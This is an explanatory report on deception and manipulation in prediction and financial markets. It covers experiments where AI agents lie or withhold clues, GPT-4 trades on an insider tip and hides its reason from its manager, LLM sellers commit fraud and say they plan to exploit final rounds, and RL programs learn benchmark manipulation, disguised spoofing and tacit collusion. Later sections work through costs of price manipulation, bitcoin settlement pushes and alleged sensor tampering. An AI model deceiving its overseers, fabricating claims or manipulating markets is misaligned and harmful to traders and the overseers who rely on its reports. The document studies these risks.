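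Telling agents to maximise their profits over all rounds, and to consider how their trades would affect others' beliefs, had no detectable effect on deception. This may be because the agents were poor at planning. In theory, bluffing means losing money on one trade to recover it on a later one, so a bluffer has to keep track of how many trades are left.

The timing of the comments suggests that the agents did not mislead others for profit. In a nine-round market, agents 1, 2 and 3 make their last trades in rounds 7, 8 and 9 respectively. An agent making its last trade can reveal its clue without reducing its profit, which will depend only on its holdings and the outcome. Compared with round 1, the odds of withholding or lying were 17% lower in round 7 and 6% lower in round 8, and neither difference was statistically significant. The odds were 46% lower in round 6, when agent 3 still had a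 trade to come.

Markets in the experiment lasted three, six or nine rounds, and agents were most candid in rounds 3, 6 and 9 regardless of the market's length. Galanis suggests that the agents treated each of those rounds as a possible ending, which looks more like imitating a familiar pattern than planning. Agent 3's place in the trading order might also explain the result, because it trades in all three of those rounds. Neither explanation fits an agent that plans around its own last trade.

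### Learning to move a benchmark

A program trained by reinforcement learning can pick up a misleading tactic without writing a word, if the tactic earns more than honest trading.

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) studied a trader who gains outside a market when prices in it are distorted. A financial benchmark is a published figure used to set payments in other contracts, and some benchmarks are calculated from recent trade prices. Suppose a benchmark is the average price of a day's trades, and a trader has a side bet that pays $100 for every cent it rises. If she overpays by 5 cents on each of 1,000 contracts, she loses $50. If this raises the average by a cent, the side bet pays $100 and she comes out $50 ahead.

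In their simulation, a single manipulator with outside holdings tied to the benchmark used either simple fixed strategies or strategies found by reinforcement learning. Manipulation reduced its gains from trading but significantly increased its gains from the benchmark, much as the vaccine manufacturer could lose on its bets but profit from extra orders.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the learning agent as misleading others about market conditions. But the other traders in the simulation followed simple rules that ignored the benchmark, so the agent could not have fooled them. The people most clearly harmed would be those who had made the opposite side bet. The researchers had also made the benchmark part of the agent's reward, so training encouraged the agent to manipulate it.

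In some markets, a trader can also profit from manipulation without a side bet, solely through the way her own trades move the price. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) first established that such strategies existed in their simulated market, then tested whether a learning agent could find them. When prices were moderately volatile, the agent found profitable manipulation even with little training data and no model of how trades affected prices. An owner who asks only for profit could therefore end up with a manipulative program without knowing that manipulation was possible.

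### Orders that are not meant to trade

Spoofing means placing orders to mislead other traders, then cancelling the orders before anyone accepts them. In the measles order book, the best bid is 29 cents. A trader with 300 contracts to sell might post a bid for 5,000 more at 28 cents, just below the best bid so that it is unlikely to trade. A program that reads the order book may treat this as a sign of strong demand and bid 32 cents. The spoofer sells to it and cancels her own bid. She has misled the program about demand without making a false statement.

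In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman simulated spoofing with two kinds of ordinary trader. One ignored the order book, and the other used it to predict prices, which made it vulnerable to false orders. An LMSR market has no order book, so a trader there can create a false impression of demand only by buying.

In *Market Manipulation* (2020), Wang and Wellman trained one program to make a spoofer's orders resemble a market maker's, and another to tell the altered orders from genuine ones. They used a simulated market to measure how well the altered orders still manipulated prices. The first program learned to imitate the market maker's pattern of quotes, and its orders looked quite different from the original spoofing. However, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* notes that the disguise made the spoofing less effective.

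The researchers supplied the spoofing strategy, so the experiment shows that a program can learn to hide manipulation, but not that it would discover manipulation on its own. Detectors are also hard to test realistically. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) describes earlier work that inserted artificial spoofing into historical records of four stocks. The traders in those records can't react to the false orders, so the paper tests its own detector in a simulated market where traders can react.

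### Collusion without an agreement

Several informed traders can keep a price wrong by all trading too little. Suppose two traders know that a contract will pay $1. Its price starts at 50 cents and rises by a cent for every ten contracts they buy in total. Both pay the final price for all their contracts. If they compete, each buys about 167 contracts, the price reaches 83 cents and each makes about $28. If each buys only 125, the price stops at 75 cents and each makes about $31.

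This restraint is hard to sustain. A trader who expects her rival to stop at 125 can buy 188 and make $35, while the rival makes only $23. People usually have to communicate to prevent such cheating.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that simple learning programs could earn profits above the competitive level without communicating with each other. In its simulations, several programs knew an asset's value and repeatedly traded it with others who did not. Each program estimated how much each possible trade would earn, given the previous round's price and asset value, and updated its estimates with experience. The programs ended up trading too cautiously in two ways.

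One way was to punish cheating. If the price moved much further than expected, which suggested that someone had traded too heavily, the programs traded aggressively for a while and everyone's profits fell. Cheating therefore lost more money than it made. The programs learned to do this when there was little random trading to hide a cheat's orders and when other investors did little to correct the price.

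The other was a learning error, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Aggressive trades have more variable results. After an unlucky result, a program lowers its estimate of the trade's profit and stops making that trade, so no later results correct the estimate, as they would if a lucky result had led it to keep trading. Over time, the programs abandon aggressive trades that would have been profitable on average. They all benefit because their rivals also trade less aggressively.

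In both cases, prices reflected less of the programs' information. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues say did not exist. The objection to the word is fair, but prices are less accurate whatever the behaviour is called. The programs stopped trading before the price reflected their information, though they did not lie or bet against it.

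All the programs used the same algorithm and settings, which made collusion easier, though Dou and colleagues say collusion does not strictly require this. They present the work as a proof of concept, not as an estimate of what happens in real markets. Their findings probably apply better to five-minute bitcoin contracts, where the same bots can meet thousands of times, than to an annual measles contract.

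### Language models with something to sell

In the best-known test of a language model under financial pressure, from 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio, pressured it to perform and gave it an illegal insider tip. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then hid the real reason from its manager, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It is now several generations old, but newer models also make false claims when doing so helps them compete.

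Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had language models act as merchants who wrote their own product listings. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true features. They counted an added claim as a fabrication only if it was false, so a correct guess about an undisclosed feature did not count. Even when instructed to be honest, models under competitive pressure fabricated claims in 63–80% of cases.

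Some of these claims may have been careless guesses, because the merchants did not know everything about their products. But the models fabricated much less when fabrication reduced their sales and a short note prompted them to reconsider after their reputation fell. A similar note given at the same times without the penalty did not have the same effect. The models could evidently avoid many of the false claims when they had a reason to, though they may not have connected the penalty to those claims without the note.

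In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers, and the sellers knew the quality of their goods. An honest seller made $4 on a high-quality item and $1 on a low-quality one. Selling a low-quality item as high-quality made the seller $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off. Nobody told the sellers to lie, and buyers could give them bad ratings afterwards.

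In an average run, about 46 of 357 sales (13%) were fraudulent, though the number varied widely between the five runs. The sellers were honest most of the time, even though a lie always earned more on a single sale. When asked about their intentions, all of them said they planned to exploit the final rounds, when bad ratings would no longer matter. These answers may overstate the problem, since the questions could have suggested the idea.

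The sellers were no less honest under financial pressure. When Lei and colleagues told them about higher fees, a price war or mounting debts, frauds fell to an average of seven to ten per run. But the sellers could also talk to one another in these runs, so the pressure may not explain the fall. The sellers also ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and newer ones may behave differently.

These merchants had a reason to lie, but the experimenters did not instruct or train them to do it. The hostile agents in the debates run by Begin and colleagues were told to argue against the truth, so their lies show mainly that a model can follow instructions. The merchants' position is closer to that of a trading agent whose owner tells it to make money. The models' original training may still have rewarded persuasive writing or discouraged lying, and experiments on finished models can't separate those influences.

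A model that lies to customers may not lie to other traders. Shoppers often have to rely on the seller's description, whereas traders know that anyone who posts a comment may have a financial stake in the price. In Galanis's markets, allowing comments had no detectable effect on accuracy, which suggests that lying there would have gained a trader little.

### What outsiders could detect

All these experiments took place in simulated or laboratory markets. On real prediction markets, researchers have measured a cruder kind of deception, wash trading, which makes Polymarket look busier than it is and doesn't require a language model or a program that learns.

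The subtler tactics would be harder to find. Polymarket's public ledger records trades, but not the misleading orders that a spoofer cancels before they are filled. Programs that collude by holding back look like cautious traders. An outsider can check an agent's comments against the facts, but cannot read its private reasoning to see whether it knew a comment was false. A lack of known cases would therefore be weak evidence that AI traders are honest.

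## How easily can a trader push a price away from the evidence?

A trader can distort a price by buying contracts until it reaches the level she wants, without placing false orders, colluding or writing anything. The harm depends on how long the price stays there. Whenever she pays more than a contract's true value, the seller can expect to profit, which gives other traders a reason to sell and push the price back down.

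### Why a manipulator might make the price more accurate

An overpriced contract attracts better-informed traders, who can profit by selling it. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator to Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model of trading. The manipulator wants the price to be close to some target, and the other traders are unsure what the target is. In the model, the average target has no effect on the price. If traders expect a campaign to push its candidate's odds up by about ten points, they discount the buying they expect from it. Only the unpredictable part of the campaign's trading moves the price, and informed traders can profit from that part.

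Suppose, for simplicity, that the manipulator's orders are random. Suppose also that a contract's true value typically differs from its price by 20 cents, and that uninformed people typically buy or sell a net 1,000 contracts. In Kyle's model, a trader who alone discovers the true value makes $100 on average. If two traders discover it, they compete and make $47 each. If the research costs $60, only one trader will do it, and her trades remove half the uncertainty about the contract's value, measured as variance.

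If a manipulator doubles the typical amount of uninformed trading, two researchers can make $94 each, while three would make $58 each, so two do the research and only a third of the uncertainty remains. The price improves because of the second researcher. A single researcher would just have traded twice as much, leaving the price no more accurate than before.

In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson concludes that a real-money market open to almost anyone should become more accurate as more rich interests are known to want to manipulate it. The argument works only if other people can find out the truth and afford to bet on it.

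In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory market for an asset that could pay one of three amounts. They told half the traders one of the two amounts it would not pay and told the rest the other, so the traders collectively knew the answer. In some markets, they gave certain traders a reason to distort the price. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) reports that these manipulators failed to make prices worse predictors of the asset's value.

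Manipulators may care more about people who watch the market than about those who trade in it. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, Oprea and colleagues asked observers to forecast the value of assets from market prices alone. Some traders had an incentive to influence those forecasts and tried to, but the researchers found no evidence that the forecasts became less accurate.

Manipulation can still do harm by making people distrust an accurate price. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), participants acting as managers used a market to help them make decisions. They relied too little on the price when manipulators were present. Mere suspicion of manipulation also led to worse decisions in markets without manipulators.

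### Raids on election markets

Rhode and Strumpf looked for the same resilience in real election markets. On 15 October 2004, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes on TradeSports, an online exchange. The exchange confirmed that a single investor's trades caused the drop. Within minutes after those trades ended, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. A month earlier, heavy selling had lowered the price by 13 points in 14 minutes, and the effect lasted about another 45 minutes.

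The October seller would have lost more than 10% of the money by buying the contracts back immediately. But the raid required only about $20,000 and got wide press coverage, including in the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf don't know the seller's motive, but if it was publicity, the price only had to stay wrong long enough for a journalist to notice.

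They also studied New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, when brokers and party officials bet openly and newspapers printed the odds. They found 19 accusations of outright manipulation among 3,701 of these prices. In presidential races, the Democrat's price rose by about 12 points around the time of alleged manipulation in the party's favour, then fell sharply on the second day. When they included races for governor and mayor, the price was still above its earlier range after five days, which they take as a sign that manipulation lasted longer in local races.

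Newspaper accusations are rough evidence. A reporter might mistake a jump in the odds caused by news for manipulation, and a manipulator nobody noticed would not appear in the data.

Rhode and Strumpf's own experiment avoids that problem. They ran it in 2000 on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university-run exchange that limited each person to $500. One of the two economists made 11 planned trades worth $3,116 in total, about 2% of all trading in the exchange's presidential markets. The economist used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back, so the trades contained no information about the election. The trades took place in the evening, when few people were watching. On average, half the effect on the price disappeared within two hours and the rest within 12.

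The exchange had one contract on who would win the most votes and another on each party's share of the vote. When the economist traded in only one, the price of the other barely moved, which suggests that other traders did not mistake the trade for news. When the economist traded in both at once, as someone with inside information might, the effect on prices lasted about a day.

### Pushes that lasted

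Eleven trades are too few to reveal a small lasting effect. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly divided 817 play-money markets into three groups. They bought "yes" in one group until the price rose by five points, bought "no" in another until it fell by five points, and left the third alone.

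The bets opened a ten-point gap between the average prices of the two groups of markets in which they were placed. Other traders only partly corrected it. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. The last figure has a margin of error of nearly three points either way, but the effect is clearly not zero.

These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than about $2 of play money to move. Manifold users could turn their winnings into charitable donations but not into cash.

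A follow-up tested whether real money would change the result. Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points in 110 of them, at an average cost of $15.72. Other traders corrected part of the change, but a gap remained on each of the six days with complete data. Among markets with a trade in the previous day, traders reversed 43% of the push in the cash markets and 51% in the play-money ones. The cash sample was small, so the two figures may not really differ, but they give no sign that real money led traders to correct prices more fully.

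Rasooly and Rozzi explain the slow correction with a model in which traders disagree about an event, have limited money and dislike risk. In its simplest version, 11 traders hold beliefs spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and an outsider pushes the price from 50 to 55 cents. The others undo only about 40% of the push, even with plenty of time to react, because undoing more would mean taking more risk than they want. The push lasts longer if traders treat the price as evidence and move their own beliefs towards it, and they don't undo any of it if they adopt the price as their belief.

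The experiment fits this model fairly well. The table compares how much of the push traders undid within a week.

| Type of Manifold market | Push undone | Comparison group | Push undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the past day | 51% | No trading in the past day | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | Not on Metaculus | 23% |
| More traders than the median | 33% | Fewer traders | 17% |
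| More total volume than the median | 31% | Less volume | 19% |

The Metaculus comparison is interesting because a forecast from another site gives traders a reason to doubt a distorted price, but only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi also did not randomly assign how busy each market was, so another feature of the busy markets may have helped their prices recover.

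### Why the results differ

The Iowa market had about 1,000 active traders, and its question was one of the most closely watched in the world. A typical Manifold market had a few dozen traders and a question that few outsiders followed. Iowa traders could check the price against polls and the exchange's other contract, whereas many Manifold traders had little to go on except the price.

The size of the push probably matters too. No plausible news would have cut Bush's chances from 54% to 10% in three minutes on an October afternoon, so traders had good reason to buy. But a five-point change on an obscure question could easily reflect something another trader knew. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that modest pushes last longer for this reason, although they did not vary the size in their main experiment. They also think a determined manipulator who bet repeatedly in the same market could do better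 than they did.

Traders' expectations may also explain some of the difference. New York's bettors knew that Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic machine, had a reputation for using election bets as propaganda, while Manifold's users had no particular reason to suspect that economists were placing random bets. Hanson and Oprea's result depends on traders knowing that a manipulator may be present, so the Manifold experiment doesn't refute it, but it does show that many small markets lack the informed traders their argument requires.

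### How much money it takes

A manipulator's share of the money in a market also matters. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a trader with far more money than the others and a fixed, mistaken belief. Their analysis gives a simple approximation for the lasting error:

price error = whale's share of the money × error in the whale's belief

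If a whale holds 30% of the money and values a contract ten points too high, it raises the price by about three points. In the simulations, the whale needed about 40% of all the money, or about 67 times the average budget of the other traders, to cause what Smart and colleagues consider a meaningful error.

The 40% figure makes markets look safer than they are because it assumes a whale whose belief is wrong by only ten points. A deliberate manipulator can trade as though an event were certain. If its true probability is 50%, the error in the formula becomes 50 points, and she needs only 20% of the money to raise the price by ten points. If the other traders have $8,000 in total, she needs $2,000.

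The formula describes how a large trader moves the price, whatever the trader's motive. In 2024, a French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket and temporarily raised Trump's odds. Smart and colleagues cite this as a reason to worry about manipulation. But Trump won, and someone with good evidence that the market was underestimating him would have placed the same bets, so observers can't tell from the price alone whether a rich trader is manipulating the market or is right.

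By then, Polymarket could absorb that money without extreme price changes. In *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, Tsang and Yang (2026) used blockchain records to estimate how far a given amount of net buying moved the price in its 2024 presidential market. Their estimate fell from about 0.518 in the early months to 0.01 by October, so the same net purchase moved the price only about a fiftieth as far. The large October bets drew in traders who took the other side, which led to heavy trading.

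The measles order book shows what such a change would mean for a manipulator. Sellers are offering 200 contracts at 31 cents, 500 at 33 cents and 1,000 at 38 cents. Suppose the next offer is at 42 cents and the true probability is 30%. To raise the midpoint from 30 to 40 cents, she buys all 1,700 of the cheaper contracts and bids 38 cents for another 1,000. The table compares this with making the same price move in an imaginary book that has 50 times as many contracts at every price, using Kalshi's trading fee from the earlier example.

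| Cost of a ten-point rise | Thin book | Book 50 times as deep |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts bought | 1,700 | 85,000 |
| Money spent on them | $607 | $30,350 |
| Average loss on them | $97 | $4,850 |
| Fees | $27 | $1,361 |
| Further average loss each time others fill her bid | $80 | $4,000 |

She spends $607 in the thin market on contracts worth $510 on average, so raising the price costs her about $124 including fees. Keeping it there may cost more, because each time other traders sell her 1,000 contracts at 38 cents, she loses another $80 on average and has to post a new bid. If nobody sells, maintaining the false price costs her nothing.

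### Thin markets on the midterms

Most markets on the 2026 congressional elections were closer to the thin book than to the presidential market of October 2024. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), Kalshi and the two Polymarket sites had opened 7,466 such markets by 10 August. The advocacy group classed 87% of them as vulnerable because they had attracted less than $10,000 in bets or very few traders held the contracts. Bets by then totaled $133 million, an average of about $18,000 per market, but much of that money was on the best-known races.

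On Polymarket's international site, 80% of these markets had fewer than 100 wallets, and only ten markets had reached 1,000 wallets. Ten wallets supplied 17% of the volume and together had bet on 426 of the 470 seats.

These figures measure how exposed the markets were to manipulation, not whether it happened. Some of those ten wallets may belong to market makers, whose orders make a price harder to move. The group also counted three months before the vote. In 2024, only 8% of the betting had taken place by that point, so many markets probably deepened later. But a false price in August could already have reached donors and journalists.

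### What AI agents could change

Prices in thin markets stay wrong partly because correcting them earns traders little. In the measles example, a trader who sells 1,000 contracts at the manipulator's 38-cent bid makes about $64 on average after fees, and ties up more than $600 until the contract settles. A person who needs an afternoon to check the facts might not bother, but the trade would be worthwhile for an agent that can do the research for a dollar or two and could watch thousands of markets at once.

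Rasooly and Rozzi note that bots looking for mispriced contracts made a large portion of Manifold's trades, yet more than half of the average push remained after two months. A simple bot that reverses every sudden move will lose money whenever the move reflects real news, but a language-model agent can look for the news before it bets. The AI system that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi suggests that such agents can find many wrong prices, though it doesn't show how well they would respond to someone who kept pushing a price back up.

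Agents could also make attacks cheaper. Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices in roughly 545 play-money markets for at most about $1,100 in total. When they repeated the experiment, they changed the size of the push, partly because repeated five-point moves might have looked suspicious. A program could vary its bets automatically. If each of the 470 congressional seats had a market with a thin order book like the measles market's, raising the price by ten points in all of them would take about $285,000 and lose about $58,000 on average, including fees, before anyone traded against the move.

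The evidence that machines would manipulate prices by themselves comes from simulations, in which reinforcement-learning programs found profitable ways to do it. The field experiments show that a mass attack on small markets is affordable, but not that an AI agent would choose to carry one out, because economists chose the targets and the bets.

Agents could also make a false price last by believing it. Language models often stay close to a market price they have been shown, and Rasooly and Rozzi's model can be used to calculate the effect. Suppose an agent's own research puts the chance of the measles contract paying at 30%, and the manipulator has raised the displayed price to 40 cents. If the agent gives the price a weight of 80% and its own research 20%, its estimate is 38%. The manipulator is bidding 38 cents, so the agent sees no profit in selling to her, which removes the selling pressure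 that would have brought the price down.

The forecasting tests that revealed this habit used real market prices, which are usually good evidence. They don't show whether a model would trust a price that someone had just distorted, or whether enough agents would trust it to keep the price wrong. In Smart and colleagues' simulations, markets recovered from a whale's influence at about the same speed whether traders gave the price a small or moderate weight. When traders relied on the price completely, recovery was slower and the price swung back and forth.

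An agent that makes its forecast before looking at the price avoids this problem. Its forecast could also give other traders an independent estimate for a local race that has no polls, as Metaculus may have done for some of the Manifold questions.

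## Do traders tamper with events, or with the records that settle bets?

When someone pushes a price away from the evidence, other traders can profit by trading against her. They can't do this when someone tampers with an event or its record, because the contract pays according to the altered result. A trader who correctly predicted what would have happened without the tampering loses her money.

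### What tampering is worth

Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, and a trader pays 5 cents each for 20,000 contracts that pay $1 if it happens. The contracts cost $1,000 and are worth $1,000 on average, so her expected profit is zero. If she then does something that raises the chance to 60%, the contracts are worth $12,000 on average, and her expected profit rises to $11,000. A trader who cares only about money will do it if it costs less than that, counting the risk of getting caught. She is still betting on what she sincerely believes, as was the trader who bribed a clerk to pad the measles count.

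Market depth limits her gain, since few markets on unlikely events have 20,000 contracts for sale at 5 cents. Suppose sellers offer 2,000 at 5 cents, 3,000 at 10 cents and 5,000 at 25 cents. She could buy them all for $1,650, and they would be worth $6,000 after she raised the chance of the event from 5% to 60%, a gain of $4,350. In an LMSR market with b at 100, the most she could gain from the same act is about $114. The sponsor would have to set b at about 9,600 for her to gain $11,000.

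Greater liquidity therefore makes it more expensive to manipulate a price, but it also increases the reward for changing the result. The larger reward matters little for a national election, which one trader can hardly change, but much more for a single thermometer reading.

### Moving bitcoin in the last ten seconds

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of settlement manipulation. It covers Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts from their launch on 12 February 2026. An "up" contract pays $1 if bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. The prices came from Chainlink, a service that combines data from many exchanges. Until August, the contract used a single price at each end of the window.

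Anyone who holds the contract can try to move that closing price by trading bitcoin itself on the spot market. Suppose bitcoin is a few dollars below its starting price with ten seconds left, and a trader holds 10,000 "up" contracts with a 45% chance of paying. She buys $1 million of bitcoin, which pushes the price up, and sells it after the window closes. If fees and worse prices cost her $500, but her purchase raised the chance of "up" to 70%, her contracts gained $2,500 and she comes out $2,000 ahead on average.

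Such a small betting market could disturb bitcoin's price because a manipulator doesn't have to match a full five minutes of bitcoin trading. In the typical five-minute window, traders exchanged about 105,000 of the contracts, while $3.15 million of bitcoin changed hands on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. But bitcoin's price typically changed by only 0.066% over a window, so when the price is close to where it began, a short burst of buying can be enough to lift it above that point.

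Dai and colleagues looked for these bursts on Binance, where the direction of the price over each window matched the official result about 85% of the time. They measured net order flow, the gap between how much bitcoin was bought and sold by traders who wanted to trade immediately. In the last ten seconds of each window, this gap was about 50% larger than in the months before Polymarket offered any of these contracts. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows where "up" still cost between 40 and 60 cents shortly before the close, when a push has the best chance of changing the result.

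Over the next ten seconds, the price reversed about a quarter of its last-minute move in the near-even windows and a tenth in the rest. There was no such reversal before the launch. Trades based on real news should move a price permanently. Most of the move did last beyond those ten seconds, however, so some of the late trading may well have reflected news.

### Pushes that changed the result

Dai and colleagues looked for the windows most likely to contain a push by dividing the net order flow in each window's last ten seconds by the flow's typical size earlier in that window. They labelled the top tenth "manipulated", which gave 1,613 of 16,073 windows. Because they chose the cut-off, this count does not estimate how often manipulation occurs. The labelled windows fell disproportionately on weekends and in the Asian and overnight hours, when less bitcoin trades and a given purchase moves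 the price further.

The table shows how often the side that Polymarket traders favoured lost. It compares windows with a large late push against the favourite to windows with no large push. The last two columns cover the period after Polymarket changed its settlement rule in August.

| Market's confidence in the favourite | Lost after a push against it, Feb–Apr | Lost in normal windows, Feb–Apr | Lost after a push against it, Aug–Oct | Lost in normal windows, Aug–Oct |
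|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 65.4% | 41.4% | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| 60–70% | 68.3% | 29.1% | 16.0% | 32.9% |
| 70–80% | 54.3% | 17.7% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| 80–90% | 54.4% | 8.7% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| 90–100% | 34.2% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

In the bottom row, the market gave one side at least a 90% chance with ten seconds left. That side normally lost 1% of the time, but when a large push went against it, it lost 34% of the time, or in about 104 of 304 windows. Someone who bought the other side at 5 cents and won a third of the time would collect nearly seven times her stake on average, before the cost of the push.

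These percentages don't establish intent, because sudden bad news could also cause heavy selling in the last ten seconds and make a favourite lose. We would therefore expect some gap between the columns even without manipulation. The better evidence of intent is that the surges appeared when the contract launched, clustered where they could change a payment, and partly reversed afterwards.

### Who made the money

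Dai and colleagues then traced profits on Polymarket's public ledger. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the labelled windows and made a total profit of at least $2,000 in them. Of roughly 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. These wallets gained $8.2 million in the labelled windows and only about $90,000 in the other windows, which were nine times as numerous. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the labelled windows, and market makers lost $0.6 million.

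The rule selects wallets that won, so it would have found some profitable ones even if every late trade had been innocent. The remaining traders would then have looked like losers. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a wallet could qualify through luck or unrelated information. The $8.2 million excludes Polymarket's fees and whatever the manipulators lost on bitcoin.

The ledger doesn't show who traded on Binance, either. Some of the 821 may never have pushed the price. A fast bot that bought "up" after bitcoin jumped but before Polymarket's odds adjusted would have profited in the same windows.

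Ordinary traders may also lose in a less visible way. In Dai and colleagues' model, everyone can see that somebody has bought "up", but not whether the buyer plans to push the bitcoin price. Firms that quote bitcoin prices treat a late purchase as a sign of a possible push, so they raise their price by less than they otherwise would. This makes the closing price a little less likely to favour any buyer of "up". A manipulator can make up for this by pushing the price, but an ordinary buyer is left with a worse contract.

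The model also implies that bitcoin becomes easier to trade just before the close, even though its price becomes less informative. Market makers worry most about trading with someone who knows more than they do, and a manipulator has no special knowledge about bitcoin. The data are consistent with this. In near-even windows, the orders waiting near the market price at the close were about 19% larger on Binance and 64% smaller on Polymarket, where market makers risk selling a manipulator the side of the bet that the manipulator is about to make win.

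### The hedging explanation

Traders can have an innocent reason to buy bitcoin near the close. A market maker that has sold many "up" contracts will lose money if bitcoin rises, so it might buy some bitcoin as insurance. That purchase could unintentionally push the price above its starting level.

Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the late bitcoin trades were market makers insuring themselves against losses. A contract that is almost certain to lose barely changes in value when bitcoin moves slightly, so a market maker that has sold it has almost nothing to insure. Yet late trades overturned a third of the results in exactly these lopsided windows. They also argue that a market maker would buy bitcoin gradually as it sold contracts. Market makers' exposure built up steadily through the window, but the matching bitcoin purchases appeared only in the final seconds.

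Their first reply is more convincing than their second. When a contract is near even, its value becomes much more sensitive to bitcoin's price as the close approaches, so a market maker might reasonably do much of its hedging at the end. Hedging could explain some of the late trading in near-even windows, but it doesn't easily explain the upsets.

### Longer contracts and average prices

Polymarket's fifteen-minute bitcoin contracts settled by the same rule and were popular before the five-minute ones existed. If round-number times or the settlement rule alone caused the surges, the fifteen-minute contracts should have shown them too. But order flow in the last ten seconds rose by only about 7% when those contracts settled, with no detectable effect on the size of price moves and no reversal.

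In the model, the difference comes from how far bitcoin has time to move. Each bitcoin order is a step up or down, and a push of fixed size pays only when the steps have nearly cancelled out. If one order in five comes from someone who knows which way the price should go, the model's formula gives a 48% chance that the steps cancel exactly after two orders, 12% after 20 and 1% after 100. A longer contract gives the price more time to move too far for a push in the last ten seconds to change the outcome.

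A rule change provided another test. The first version of the paper appeared on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it in mid-July. On 7 August Polymarket began to settle bets by an average price instead of a single price, and from 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds. Under the 60-second average, a push confined to the last ten seconds moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much as it would under a single price.

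Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the 60-second average. Using the same rule as before, they identified 921 wallets as manipulators in the earlier period. These wallets made $7.4 million in the labelled windows before the switch and $8,000 in such windows afterwards. Some of that fall would have happened even without the switch, because the wallets were chosen for having won, and those that won by luck were unlikely to keep winning.

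Bitcoin trading gives cleaner evidence because it doesn't depend on which wallets won. The final jump in order flow fell from 30% above its original level to 13%, and it no longer clustered in near-even windows, where the old rule had made extra orders profitable. Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their trades over the whole minute.

### The Paris thermometer

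Bitcoin manipulators only had to trade, but people can physically tamper with other records. Until April 2026, Polymarket used a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. The station is by a public road, according to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*.

On the evening of 6 April, the temperature reading jumped by 4°C in 12 minutes and passed 22°C. Euronews (2026) reports that one user made almost €30,000 by betting that it would exceed 21°C, when most people expected about 18°C.

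The recorded temperature spiked again on 15 April. It had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when it jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the spike.

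NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a trader bet $119 that the day's high would not be 18°C and made a profit of $21,398. The trader paid roughly half a cent per contract, so a high of 18°C must have looked almost certain, as did the bitcoin favourites that lost in the last ten seconds. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, and the account disappeared after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

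Météo-France, the national weather service, complained to the airport police that someone had tampered with an automated data system. According to DL News, it based the complaint on physical findings on one of its instruments as well as on the readings. The physical findings make a fault or a freak gust of warm air less likely, but they don't identify a culprit. The story that someone used a hair dryer began as an online rumour, and nobody has confirmed it.

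French police were investigating on 23 April. No news outlet appears to have confirmed an arrest since then, so the link between the winning bets and the sensor is still only suspected. Polymarket moved its Paris contracts to a station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April but did not cancel the suspicious contracts or refund anyone, according to dev.ua. In July the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, citing weak integrity (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*).

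The two contracts attracted a total of about $1.4 million in bets, but false readings could also have harmed people who hadn't bet. Airports use such readings to choose runways and space out aircraft. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the anomaly, noticed it because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically when the weather meets stated conditions. A false reading could have triggered or blocked those payments.

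### Reporters, maps and players

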